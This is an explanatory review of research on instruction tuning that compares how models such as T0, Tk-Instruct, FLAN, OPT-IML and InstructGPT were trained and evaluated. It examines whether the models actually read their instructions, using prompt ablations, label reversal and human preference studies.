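T0 has the same number of parameters as Tk-Instruct and also builds on T5. It had matched or beaten GPT-3 on most of its own tests, but on Super-NaturalInstructions it scored 13 points below GPT-3 and only two points above T5 without instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were too different in style from those in T0's training data.

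An example in *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference. It presents one question from COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, as it appears in three collections. The model reads "The terrorist set off the bomb" and must choose between "The bomb exploded" and "The bomb was deactivated".

| Collection | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition that explains the choice, the layout of the input and the two permitted answers | 1 |
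| The pool behind T0 | "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative." | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | "What is the effect?", followed by the options | The bomb exploded. |

A model that has learned to write out its choice would score zero on Super-NaturalInstructions even when it picks the right sentence. The long definition may also have confused T0, and so may the two examples, since T0's training prompts had none.

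There is some evidence that adding examples can be enough to lower T0's performance. Iyer and colleagues tested a version of T0 on its usual datasets and prompts, with and without five worked examples. Its accuracy on RTE, one of the entailment datasets, fell from 80.2% without examples to 47.3% with them, slightly worse than guessing. They scored RTE by rank classification, so the drop can't be due to T0 writing its answers in the wrong form. T0's score of 32.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions probably reflects a mixture of these problems, which makes it hard to use as a measure of how well T0 performs on new tasks.

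Models tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions also scored poorly on benchmarks built by other groups. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the collection, and it scored 35.6% on the MMLU exam questions and 10.4% on BIG-Bench Hard. The same model scored 41.4% and 28.1% when tuned on FLAN's 62 datasets instead. Adding examples to the test prompts didn't close the gap.

Even within one collection, a small mismatch between training and test prompts can lower scores. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (Isonuma, Mori and Sakata, 2023) trained a T5 with 220 million parameters on the same 757 tasks and tested it on the same 119, giving it only definitions at test time. The model scored 33.8 when its training prompts also had only definitions, and 27.7 when they had a definition and one positive example. The model trained with examples had seen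 more information about each task, so it had presumably come to rely on an example that was missing from the test. Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model lost less than three points from the same change, which suggests that larger models are less sensitive to this mismatch.

### More tasks or more kinds of task?

Tk-Instruct's score rose steadily each time Wang and colleagues multiplied the number of training tasks, up to all 757. Adding more items per task stopped helping at about 64. Training on more tasks could also partly make up for a smaller model. A T5 with well under a billion parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4.

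In real collections, adding tasks also adds new subjects, formats and kinds of answer, so the effect of the number of tasks is hard to isolate. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model had to apply it to a longer string. They trained small models from scratch on a million examples in total and changed only the number of different rules. Models that saw fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, however many examples of each rule they had, while models that saw 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

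The variety of rules mattered as well as their number. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on rules whose strings had a regular pattern, such as repeated letters or mirror images. Models trained on one kind of pattern failed completely on less regular strings, even with many rules, but models trained on a mixture of three kinds could succeed.

A threshold of 400 rules has no obvious equivalent for language tasks. Every rule in the main experiment calls for the same operation with different letters, so a new instruction there is more like a familiar template with new letters than a type of task held out of training. But the second experiment fits what happened to Super-NaturalInstructions, which has many tasks in a single format. Longpre and colleagues similarly caution that adding too many tasks from one source may stop helping.

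### Flan-PaLM and OPT-IML

In late 2022, two companies merged the existing task collections. Google combined the data behind FLAN and T0 with Super-NaturalInstructions and some reasoning, dialogue and programming data, for a total of 1,836 tasks. It tuned T5 and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on these tasks to produce Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM.

Google's team withheld MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard from training, but these are not held-out tasks in the sense used by the original FLAN study. MMLU's questions are multiple choice, a format that is common in the training data. BIG-Bench Hard's tasks were chosen because PaLM did worse on them than human raters, not because they belong to a particular type. Entailment, which had been a main test of generalization for both FLAN and T0, was now part of the training.

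In Longpre and colleagues' experiments with T5, adding more training tasks steadily raised scores on MMLU, but scores on tasks in the training data peaked at about 200 tasks and then declined. When tested on MMLU with examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.4%, but only 38.7% if its training had included no prompts with examples. Training without balancing the different data sources lowered its zero-shot score from 50.3% to 45.4%.

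Meta's OPT-IML drew on 1,991 tasks from eight collections and used 1,545 of them to tune OPT, a family of models similar to GPT-3. Iyer and colleagues held out three kinds of test data: whole categories of task, some tasks from categories that were otherwise in the training data, and new items from the training tasks. To catch leaks between training and test tasks, they searched for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs of tasks by hand. As they increased the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024, scores rose on the held-out categories and held-out tasks but stayed flat on new items from the training tasks.

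The gain from tuning depended on the source of the test prompts. On the story-ending dataset StoryCloze, tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter OPT's score from 82.9% to 83.3% with prompts in GPT-3's style. With prompts from T0's pool, the average score rose from 57.0% to 95.0%. Iyer and colleagues suggest that one benefit of tuning is that prompts need less careful adjustment.

Iyer and colleagues also had difficulty telling whether a model had failed to do a task or had failed to give the answer in the required form. Adding ordinary dialogue as 0.5% of the training data lowered the zero-shot score on detecting stereotypes from 58.9 to 51.9. When they read the model's outputs, they found that it had become worse at keeping to the required answer format, although the lower score alone could have been taken as a sign of more bias.

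## Were the models reading the instructions?

A high score on a held-out task shows that a model gave the right answers, but not that it learned what to do from the instruction. Someone who saw only the two sentences about the dogs and the words "yes" and "no" could probably guess the question, and a model trained on dozens of similar datasets might too. On tasks with a fixed set of labels, a model can also score much higher just by learning to reply with one of them. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tested these explanations by removing or altering the instructions.

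### Tuning without instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN had benefited only from training on many tasks. They tuned one copy of the base model on inputs and outputs without instructions, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." They tuned another with only the task and dataset names before each input. Both copies did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out task clusters.

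The comparison is a little unfair to the first copy. Wei and colleagues tested it with FLAN's instructions, a kind of prompt it had never seen in tuning, because a bare input would not have indicated what to do. (A smaller mismatch lowered the score of Isonuma and colleagues' model by six points.) The second copy did worse than FLAN whether they tested it with dataset names or with instructions. But the name of an unfamiliar dataset carries little information, and the prompts with dataset names presumably lacked the list of permitted answers in FLAN's classification prompts. So instructions helped, but the experiment can't show which part of them did.

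To compare different parts of an instruction, Wang and colleagues tuned copies of the 3-billion-parameter T5 on different kinds of prompt and tested each copy on every kind. The task label in this table is a short string with the dataset's name and the task's category, and the scores are ROUGE-L.

| Prompts in tuning | Tested with task label | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with definition and two examples |
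|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task label | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model scored 45.0 when tuned and tested with definitions, and 21.2 with task labels instead. A program that copies the output of an example scores 28.5. The lower score with labels is less surprising given that a task label doesn't specify whether to answer "1" or "yes".

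About half of the gap does not come from training on definitions. The copy tuned on task labels saw no definitions during tuning, but it still scored 33.3 when the test prompts included them. The pretrained T5 could evidently already use some of that text, though perhaps only the names of the labels.

Tuning on one kind of prompt didn't transfer well to another. The copy tuned on definitions scored 36.4 when it got only examples, and the copy tuned on examples scored 22.4 when it got only definitions, barely better than with task labels alone. If instruction tuning had taught the model to work out a task from whatever the prompt offers, these scores should have been much higher.

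### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for entailment:

- **Instructive** templates ask the right question, for example whether we are justified in saying the second sentence.
- **Misleading** templates ask for a different task, such as judging whether the second sentence paraphrases the first or whether the text is sports news.
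- **Irrelevant** templates contain a stray remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long.
- **Null** templates contain the two sentences and nothing else.

Webson and Pavlick scored models ranging from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3 on RTE by rank classification, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Without examples, only the versions of T0 did much better than chance. They therefore also trained the smaller models on 4 to 256 labelled items in each template, and put 16 solved items in GPT-3's prompt.

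Given labelled items, every model did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, and GPT-3 did about as well with misleading ones too. Null templates were generally much worse. But models can learn the task from the labelled items themselves, and a person who had studied 16 solved items might not need the instruction either.

The zero-shot results for T0 are a more direct test. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version trained on more datasets but still not on entailment, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other category. It still did remarkably well with some bad prompts. When the template contained the question "Is that grammatically correct?", it scored 78%, the same as with a proper question. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that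 answered the grammar question correctly would always say yes and score 52.7%. When the template contained a remark about how annoying inflections are, T0++ scored 72%.

The templates that asked whether one sentence paraphrased the other give similar evidence. In a sample of 30 RTE items, one of the researchers counted 17 in which the second sentence followed from the first, but only one paraphrase. A model that judged paraphrases would therefore be marked right on about 14 of the 30. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with templates of this sort as with instructive ones.

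These results show that a good entailment score doesn't prove a model has read the question. They don't show that models ignore their prompts, because then null templates would have worked as well as the others. Some irrelevant templates also contain hints about the task. The one about bonito flakes puts the second sentence in quotation marks and ends with a question mark, and Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect on irrelevant templates. They suggest that a prompt may influence which features of the data a model uses, even if the model doesn't interpret the prompt as a person would.

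Webson was also a lead author of the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. In it, the team wrote that they "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization" and claimed only that prompts are a convenient format for training on many tasks. T0's scores hold whatever the explanation, but the usual description of T0 as a model that follows instructions depends on why prompts help.

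### How much of a definition does a model need?

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a T5 with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. In one experiment, they reduced each definition to its list of permitted labels, or removed it if the task involved free writing. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models with full definitions. However, every prompt included two worked examples, and in Wang and colleagues' table, adding the definition to two examples raises the score by only five points.

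Kung and Peng also trained models on examples whose outputs had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference to the test scores. With 200, the models trained on correct examples scored slightly higher. When the wrong examples were in the test prompts instead, scores fell, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". So the models did learn something from the examples in the test prompts.

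They then compared instruction tuning with guessing. A program that picks a permitted label at random gets 42.6% of the classification items right. The untuned T5 got 13%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels. After tuning on a single item per task, 97% of its outputs were permitted labels and its accuracy was 43%, almost the same as guessing. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, about nine points better than guessing, and learning the form of the answer can't account for that difference.

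The same analysis partly explains T0's poor score on Super-NaturalInstructions. T0 got 34.0% of the classification items right, which is worse than guessing, but only 65% of its outputs were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted label, it scored 51.3%. Their own model, tuned on ten items per task, scored 47.1% under the same restriction. T0 was still far behind their model on writing tasks, with a ROUGE-L of 27.4 against 42.2.

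Kung and Peng repeated the experiment with reduced definitions on a few other models. One was Alpaca, a version of Meta's language model LLaMA tuned on 52,000 requests and answers that an OpenAI model had generated.

| Model | Score | Full instructions | Reduced instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3B, retrained | Overall | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA, 7B, tuned on the collection | Classification, exact match | 59.2 | 56.6 |
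| LLaMA, 7B, tuned on the collection | Writing, ROUGE-L | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B, no further tuning | Classification, exact match | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca, 7B, no further tuning | Writing, ROUGE-L | 44.4 | 34.8 |

The T0 result is the strongest evidence against the idea that models need to read the instructions, because T0's prompts contain no worked examples to use instead. The reduced prompts kept the labels, and the model saw the same kind of prompt in training and testing, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the FLAN experiment. Alpaca, however, lost almost ten points on writing tasks without the definition, even with an example in the prompt. Part of that loss may have occurred because Alpaca wasn't trained on reduced prompts.

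Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, worked out which parts of a definition matter. They sorted the text of every definition by content, removed one type of content at a time and retrained the model after each change. All prompts kept two examples. These are the ROUGE-L scores of a 3-billion-parameter T5 on 76 tasks that they set aside from the training tasks:

| Text about the task | All tasks | Classification | Writing |
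|---|---|---|---|
| Full definition | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Category, domain, type of reasoning and labels only | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| Definition without the description of the input | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Definition with its words in random order | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| No definition | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Definition without any information about labels | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |

Without the information about labels, the rest of the definition did not help. A scrambled definition was better than none, so the model benefited somewhat from individual words. But putting the words in the right order added another five points, which is hard to explain if the model was using only the label information.

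Better evidence that the models were reading comes from deleting the explanations of what the labels mean. For tasks whose labels had already appeared in training, deleting the list of labels made no difference, but deleting the explanations lowered scores by 13 points. A model that reads the explanations should do worse without them, because a familiar label such as "yes" can mean something different in each task. The larger model also relied on the explanations more. Without them, the 3-billion-parameter T5 lost almost ten points on classification, while the 770-million-parameter T5, the size that Kung and Peng used, lost only three. Their main result may therefore understate how much larger models read, although LLaMA, which is larger still, lost only about three points in their own test.

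### Reversing the labels

A model that guesses the task from its format should fail if the instruction gives the answers an unexpected meaning. Webson and Pavlick ran a similar test by training models to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise, but the prompts never mentioned these new meanings, so the models had to infer them from the training items. After 32 training items, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower than with the ordinary labels. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog".

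In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) wrote instructions that state which word the model should output for each label, a mapping called a verbalizer. They used nine datasets with two labels each and gave the models no examples. For a positive film review, a natural instruction asks for "positive", a neutral one asks for a word such as "foo", and an unnatural one asks for "negative".

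Suppose a model gets 95% of the reviews right with natural labels. When the instruction reverses the labels, it should get about 95% if it follows the instruction, about 50% if it guesses, and about 5% if it ignores the reversal and answers as usual. Rank classification on an ordinary entailment dataset can't distinguish these cases.

The strongest OpenAI models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones. This is good evidence that they read the instruction, since nothing about a film review suggests the answer "foo". Smaller models did worse with neutral labels. With unnatural labels, all sizes of Flan-T5 and OPT-IML averaged below 50%, so they often gave the usual answer.

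GPT-4 averaged about 50% when the instruction swapped the datasets' own label names, but it wasn't guessing. Its accuracy fell by only five points on the film reviews, but by 99 points on SICK, an entailment dataset, where it got almost every item wrong. The instruction was equally explicit in both cases. Li and colleagues suspect that the swap is harder to carry out on entailment because entailment takes more reasoning. Asking the models to think step by step helped a lot on entailment, though GPT-4 still averaged 24 points less than with natural labels. So a model can follow an instruction on one task and fail to follow the same instruction on another, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

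### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Webson and Pavlick's or Kung and Peng's experiments on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Kung and Peng's method requires retraining the model, which outsiders can't do with a closed one. Webson and Pavlick's prompts would be easy to reuse, but current models have probably been trained on so much entailment that it would no longer be a held-out task.

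*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki et al., 2025) later used label reversal to test small Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after further training on images. The models generally followed the label instructions less well after that training, but the decline tended to be smaller if the training data included instructions about the form of the answer.

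In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent equivalent of the irrelevant-template test. They had a model write system prompts (general instructions that come before the user's request) unrelated to the task, kept the ones that gave the best accuracy and repeated this for several rounds. With the winning prompts, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with a prompt to think step by step. But the model could still see each question, so it didn't need the system prompt to identify the task. The search also picked the best of many candidates, whereas the step-by-step prompt had a single fixed wording. The study shows that irrelevant text can change a model's accuracy, which is a weaker claim than Webson and Pavlick's.

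*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam questions. The models were told to pick an option and respond with only its label, and any extra text made the answer wrong. Average accuracy was 63% when the labels were numbers, 42% when they were letters and 33% when they were Roman numerals. Two Phi-3 models from Microsoft scored about 64% with numbers and almost zero with letters. They could evidently answer many of the questions, so the failure was in how they wrote their answers. Deleting the instruction lowered average accuracy by only two points when the labels were numbers, but by 11 points when they were Roman numerals. With numbered options, the models mostly responded with just a label whether or not they were told to.

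## Why did InstructGPT's authors turn from NLP tasks to users' own prompts?

OpenAI's customers could send its language models requests through an online interface called the Playground, and few of those requests resembled entailment questions. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained to follow such requests, and tested it mainly on customers' prompts. They argued that public NLP datasets don't reflect how people use language models. But later that year, a model with a sixteenth of InstructGPT's parameters beat it by almost ten points on a benchmark built from such datasets.

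### A test made of customers' prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good responses to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The labelers also ranked models' outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning, using the second model's predictions as the reward.

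The test set has 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average. They all come from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, so a model is not tested on a slight variation of a prompt that the same customer wrote for training.

For each prompt, a labeler read outputs from several models and rated each output from 1 to 7. The labeler also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it attempted the wrong task, made up information or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed.

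The main score is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which labelers preferred a model's output to that of a fixed baseline. The baseline was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone. The researchers chose it because it performed near the middle of the models they compared. Against a very weak baseline, every model would win nearly always, and the scores would hardly differ. The largest InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against this baseline. A win rate doesn't show whether either output was good, which is one reason to also collect the ratings from 1 to 7.

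Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

### The case against NLP datasets

Labelers also sorted customers' prompts by use. The examples here paraphrase ones that OpenAI's researchers made up to resemble real prompts.

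| Use | Share of prompts (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6 | Write a short story about a bear who goes to the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 | Suggest ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4 | Reply as a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6 | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
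| Summarization | 4.2 | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5 | Rate how sarcastic the writer of a text is |
| Other | 3.5 | Look something up on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6 | Give the moral of a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9 | List the place names in an article |

Classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18% of users' prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues argue that researchers design public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, which favours classification and question answering. They add that such datasets can't easily match the variety of real users' prompts.

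The 18% is a low estimate of the overlap. FLAN and T0 also trained on summarization, and FLAN trained on translation, which this table puts under rewriting. FLAN's reversed templates, such as those that ask for a film review, also cover a little open-ended writing. Adding rewriting, summarization and extraction to the 18% brings the total to about 31%, which still leaves more than two thirds of customers' prompts outside the usual NLP categories.

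To test whether this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues tuned two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on T0's. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt.

The comparison was reasonably fair to FLAN and T0. All the models had the same base and number of parameters. For each dataset, the team kept the version that scored best with the reward model used to train InstructGPT, which favoured models that labelers would like. On FLAN's data, that score stopped improving after about 400,000 training examples, which suggests that longer training wouldn't have helped.

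Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole result either, because the baseline was trained without it and still beat the FLAN and T0 versions, which won only 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the baseline. OpenAI had fine-tuned the baseline on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the FLAN and T0 versions on 896,000 examples each. On this test, a small amount of data written for the purpose produced better-rated answers than a lot of data from research datasets. But the win rates are averages over all kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether the FLAN and T0 versions also lost on classification.

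In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the data behind FLAN and T0 as "not fully representative" of how people use language models.

A different team, led by another Ouyang, later found a similar gap in a larger sample. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,911 public datasets with about 94,000 pieces of conversation from ShareGPT, a collection to which ChatGPT users voluntarily contribute. Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the datasets, whereas almost all the users' requests called for free-form text. GPT-4 assigned these labels, and three graduate students who checked 100 of its labels for users' requests found none that were plainly incorrect. People who share their conversations may not be typical users, though.

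The ShareGPT sample also differs from OpenAI's. About a fifth of it is help with programming, which has no category in OpenAI's list of uses. The mix of uses can change even within a single product. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, one study found that requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations, while writing declined from 36%. Requests for information are close to question answering, so OpenAI's figure of 18% is specific to its early customers, and a test made of users' prompts needs replacing as those users change.

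### How did a smaller model beat InstructGPT?

On Super-NaturalInstructions, Tk-Instruct beat the much larger InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, 62.0 to 52.1.

| | InstructGPT's evaluation | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Customers' prompts | Research tasks with definitions and two examples |
| Usual answer | A piece of writing | A label or a short text |
| New to the main model | The customer | The type of task |
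| Score | Labelers' preference | Word overlap with a reference |
| Result | InstructGPT beats GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's or T0's data | Tk-Instruct beats InstructGPT |

Both results can be true because a test's mix of requests can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A, tuned on research datasets, succeeds on 80% of short-answer requests and 40% of open-ended ones, and model B, tuned on users' prompts, succeeds on 60% and 70% (the numbers are invented). If 18% of a test's requests need short answers, A scores

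0.18 × 80 + 0.82 × 40 = 47

and B scores 68. If the share is 90%, A scores 76 and B scores 61. The ranking reverses when short answers make up 60% of the test, although neither model has changed.

Each model was tested on prompts that resembled its training data. InstructGPT's training and test prompts came from the same service, and Tk-Instruct was trained on hundreds of other tasks in the same format as its test tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection, which was used to train and test Tk-Instruct, is skewed towards short responses.

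Each score also suited the model that won. A labeler can reward a good story even though no single reference answer exists for it, while ROUGE-L favours a model that gives only a label. But the type of score probably mattered less than the type of request, since the results closely tracked ROUGE-L when Wang and colleagues had crowdworkers compare outputs with the reference answers.

Training on research datasets was not enough to beat InstructGPT on a research benchmark. T0, which had trained on such datasets with shorter prompts, scored far below InstructGPT. So the model that did beat InstructGPT got its advantage from training on requests that closely resembled the test.

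The two studies also didn't compare the same models. Ouyang and colleagues never tested Tk-Instruct, and their FLAN and T0 versions were copies of GPT-3, not the original models. For InstructGPT, Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-001, the version on OpenAI's service. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models on the service were updated versions trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this method wasn't the reinforcement learning described in the InstructGPT paper. A comment under the post relays OpenAI's later explanation that the next version, text-davinci-002, was fine-tuned on demonstrations and on outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It is therefore unclear from the score of 52.1 how the paper's own InstructGPT would have done.

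A cleaner example of the same disagreement is in the InstructGPT paper itself, where Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT on NLP datasets as well. These are zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage) | Word overlap | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | Word overlap | 64.3 | 59.9 |
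| French to English translation | BLEU, a measure of overlap | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| RTE (entailment) | Accuracy | 56.3 | 66.8 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a text) | Accuracy | 78.1 | 80.7 |

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, yet it scored little more than half as high as GPT-3 on DROP. The wording of InstructGPT's answers may explain part of that drop. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that gave the same answer in a full sentence would lose more than half the marks. The researchers called such drops in benchmark scores an "alignment tax", and had already reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning.

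Ouyang and colleagues still considered NLP tasks a kind of instruction that language models should be able to carry out, and they wrote that the broadest instruction-following model would combine data from these tasks with users' own prompts.

### Explicit and implicit intentions

The FLAN and T0 papers treated instruction following as a way to get models to do new tasks. Ouyang and colleagues treated it as part of alignment, which they defined as getting a model to act in accordance with its user's intentions. Those intentions could be explicit, such as wanting the model to follow an instruction, or implicit, such as wanting its response to be truthful and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

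The team asked labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful included answering the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it", and not rambling. Being truthful could mean rejecting the question's premise. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response would point out that she didn't. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

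This makes it hard to use preferences to measure instruction following alone. For example, on tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of InstructGPT's wins may therefore have come from being more accurate, even when both models had followed the instructions.

The two kinds of intention can also conflict. InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt explicitly asked for it. A user who asks for toxic text presumably wants it, so harmlessness is more plausibly what other people, or OpenAI, would want than that user's implicit intention. The team also changed its priorities during the project, with labelers putting helpfulness first when they judged outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues accept that instructions,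 intentions, preferences and values differ, and say they used inferred intention for simplicity.

### An early question about constraints

One of the yes-or-no questions was whether the output satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The paper's example is "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Labelers found explicit constraints unrelated to safety in 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

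A separate question asked whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction or task. These two questions and the overall rating could have distinguished the two bad replies in the example about the dogs. The paragraph-long reply would fail the question about constraints, while the wrong "No" would pass it but get a low rating.

InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both questions. But Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it did worse when an instruction contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or a constraint that is hard for language models, such as writing a summary in a given number of sentences. They observed this informally and didn't measure a failure rate. The yes-or-no question gives only one answer for the whole output, so a list of nine suitable films and a list of ten films set in Italy would both get "no".

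T0's tests had left out most counting tasks, but OpenAI's customers asked for specific lengths and numbers of items, so a test made from their prompts had to include such requests.

### Guessing what the user meant

The test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, many of which give the start of a text for the model to continue. The results were similar, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse than in the first comparison.

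Users also adapt their prompts to the model they have. At the start of the project, labelers had to write many of the training prompts because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. A collection of users' prompts therefore partly reflects what users have learned will work. OpenAI's early customers were also an unusual group, because the company chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

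A larger problem is that the labelers were not the users. They saw only the prompt and had to infer what its writer wanted. They marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear. One sample prompt consists of the words "start with where".

Labelers who had helped to produce the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that every comparison had a right answer, that there were no ties, and that each labeler independently chose correctly with probability p. Two labelers would then agree with probability

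p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. On these assumptions, a single judgment would be wrong about one time in six. That is tolerable for an average over thousands of comparisons, and errors of this size couldn't turn two equally good models into an 85% win rate. It is less acceptable for deciding whether a model handled one particular prompt well, and for cost reasons only one labeler judged most comparisons.

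Some of the disagreement may also be about taste, in which case there is no right answer. Labelers can agree without understanding the user, because two people can misread a prompt in the same way. OpenAI had selected its labelers partly for how well their rankings matched those of its researchers. To check whether the results depended on that selection, the team hired a second group without a screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate and agreed with one another 77% of the time, but they came from the same two hiring companies and also had to guess what users wanted.

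A later benchmark takes its criteria from users instead. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) draws on real conversations in nine languages and uses people's comments on the responses to identify what they wanted. One user, for example, wanted a revised poem to be direct and to keep its original style. Users often commented on several aspects of a response at once, such as its tone and structure, which a single preference between two outputs can't record. The method works only for users who explain what was wrong, so it can't cover people who got what they wanted or gave up without comment.

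## How did AI judges score instruction following in chatbots?

OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with other models relied on private prompts and about 40 paid labelers, so outside researchers could not repeat it. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) used a public substitute, a set of 252 newly written requests of the kind a user might make. It tested the same models on these requests and on Super-NaturalInstructions. People judged the responses to the 252 requests, but within about six months other groups were using GPT-4 as the judge.

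### The same models on two tests

Self-Instruct is a method for producing training data with little human writing. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and had it generate more, which gave about 52,000 instructions with inputs and answers. In a sample of 200, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data and, for comparison, fine-tuned other copies on 50,000 items each from the training data of T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions.

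One test gave models the definition of each of the 119 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, but no examples. The other used the 252 new requests, which cover areas such as email, social media and programming. Two of the people who wrote the requests rated each response from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid), because ordinary crowdworkers can't judge some responses, such as computer programs.

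| Model | ROUGE-L on 119 research tasks | People's ratings on 252 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | Mostly unable to respond |
| GPT-3, tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | Far below GPT-3 tuned on its own data |
| GPT-3, tuned on its own data | 39.9 | About 5 points below InstructGPT |
| InstructGPT | 40.8 | Best of these five |
| GPT-3, tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | Far below GPT-3 tuned on its own data |

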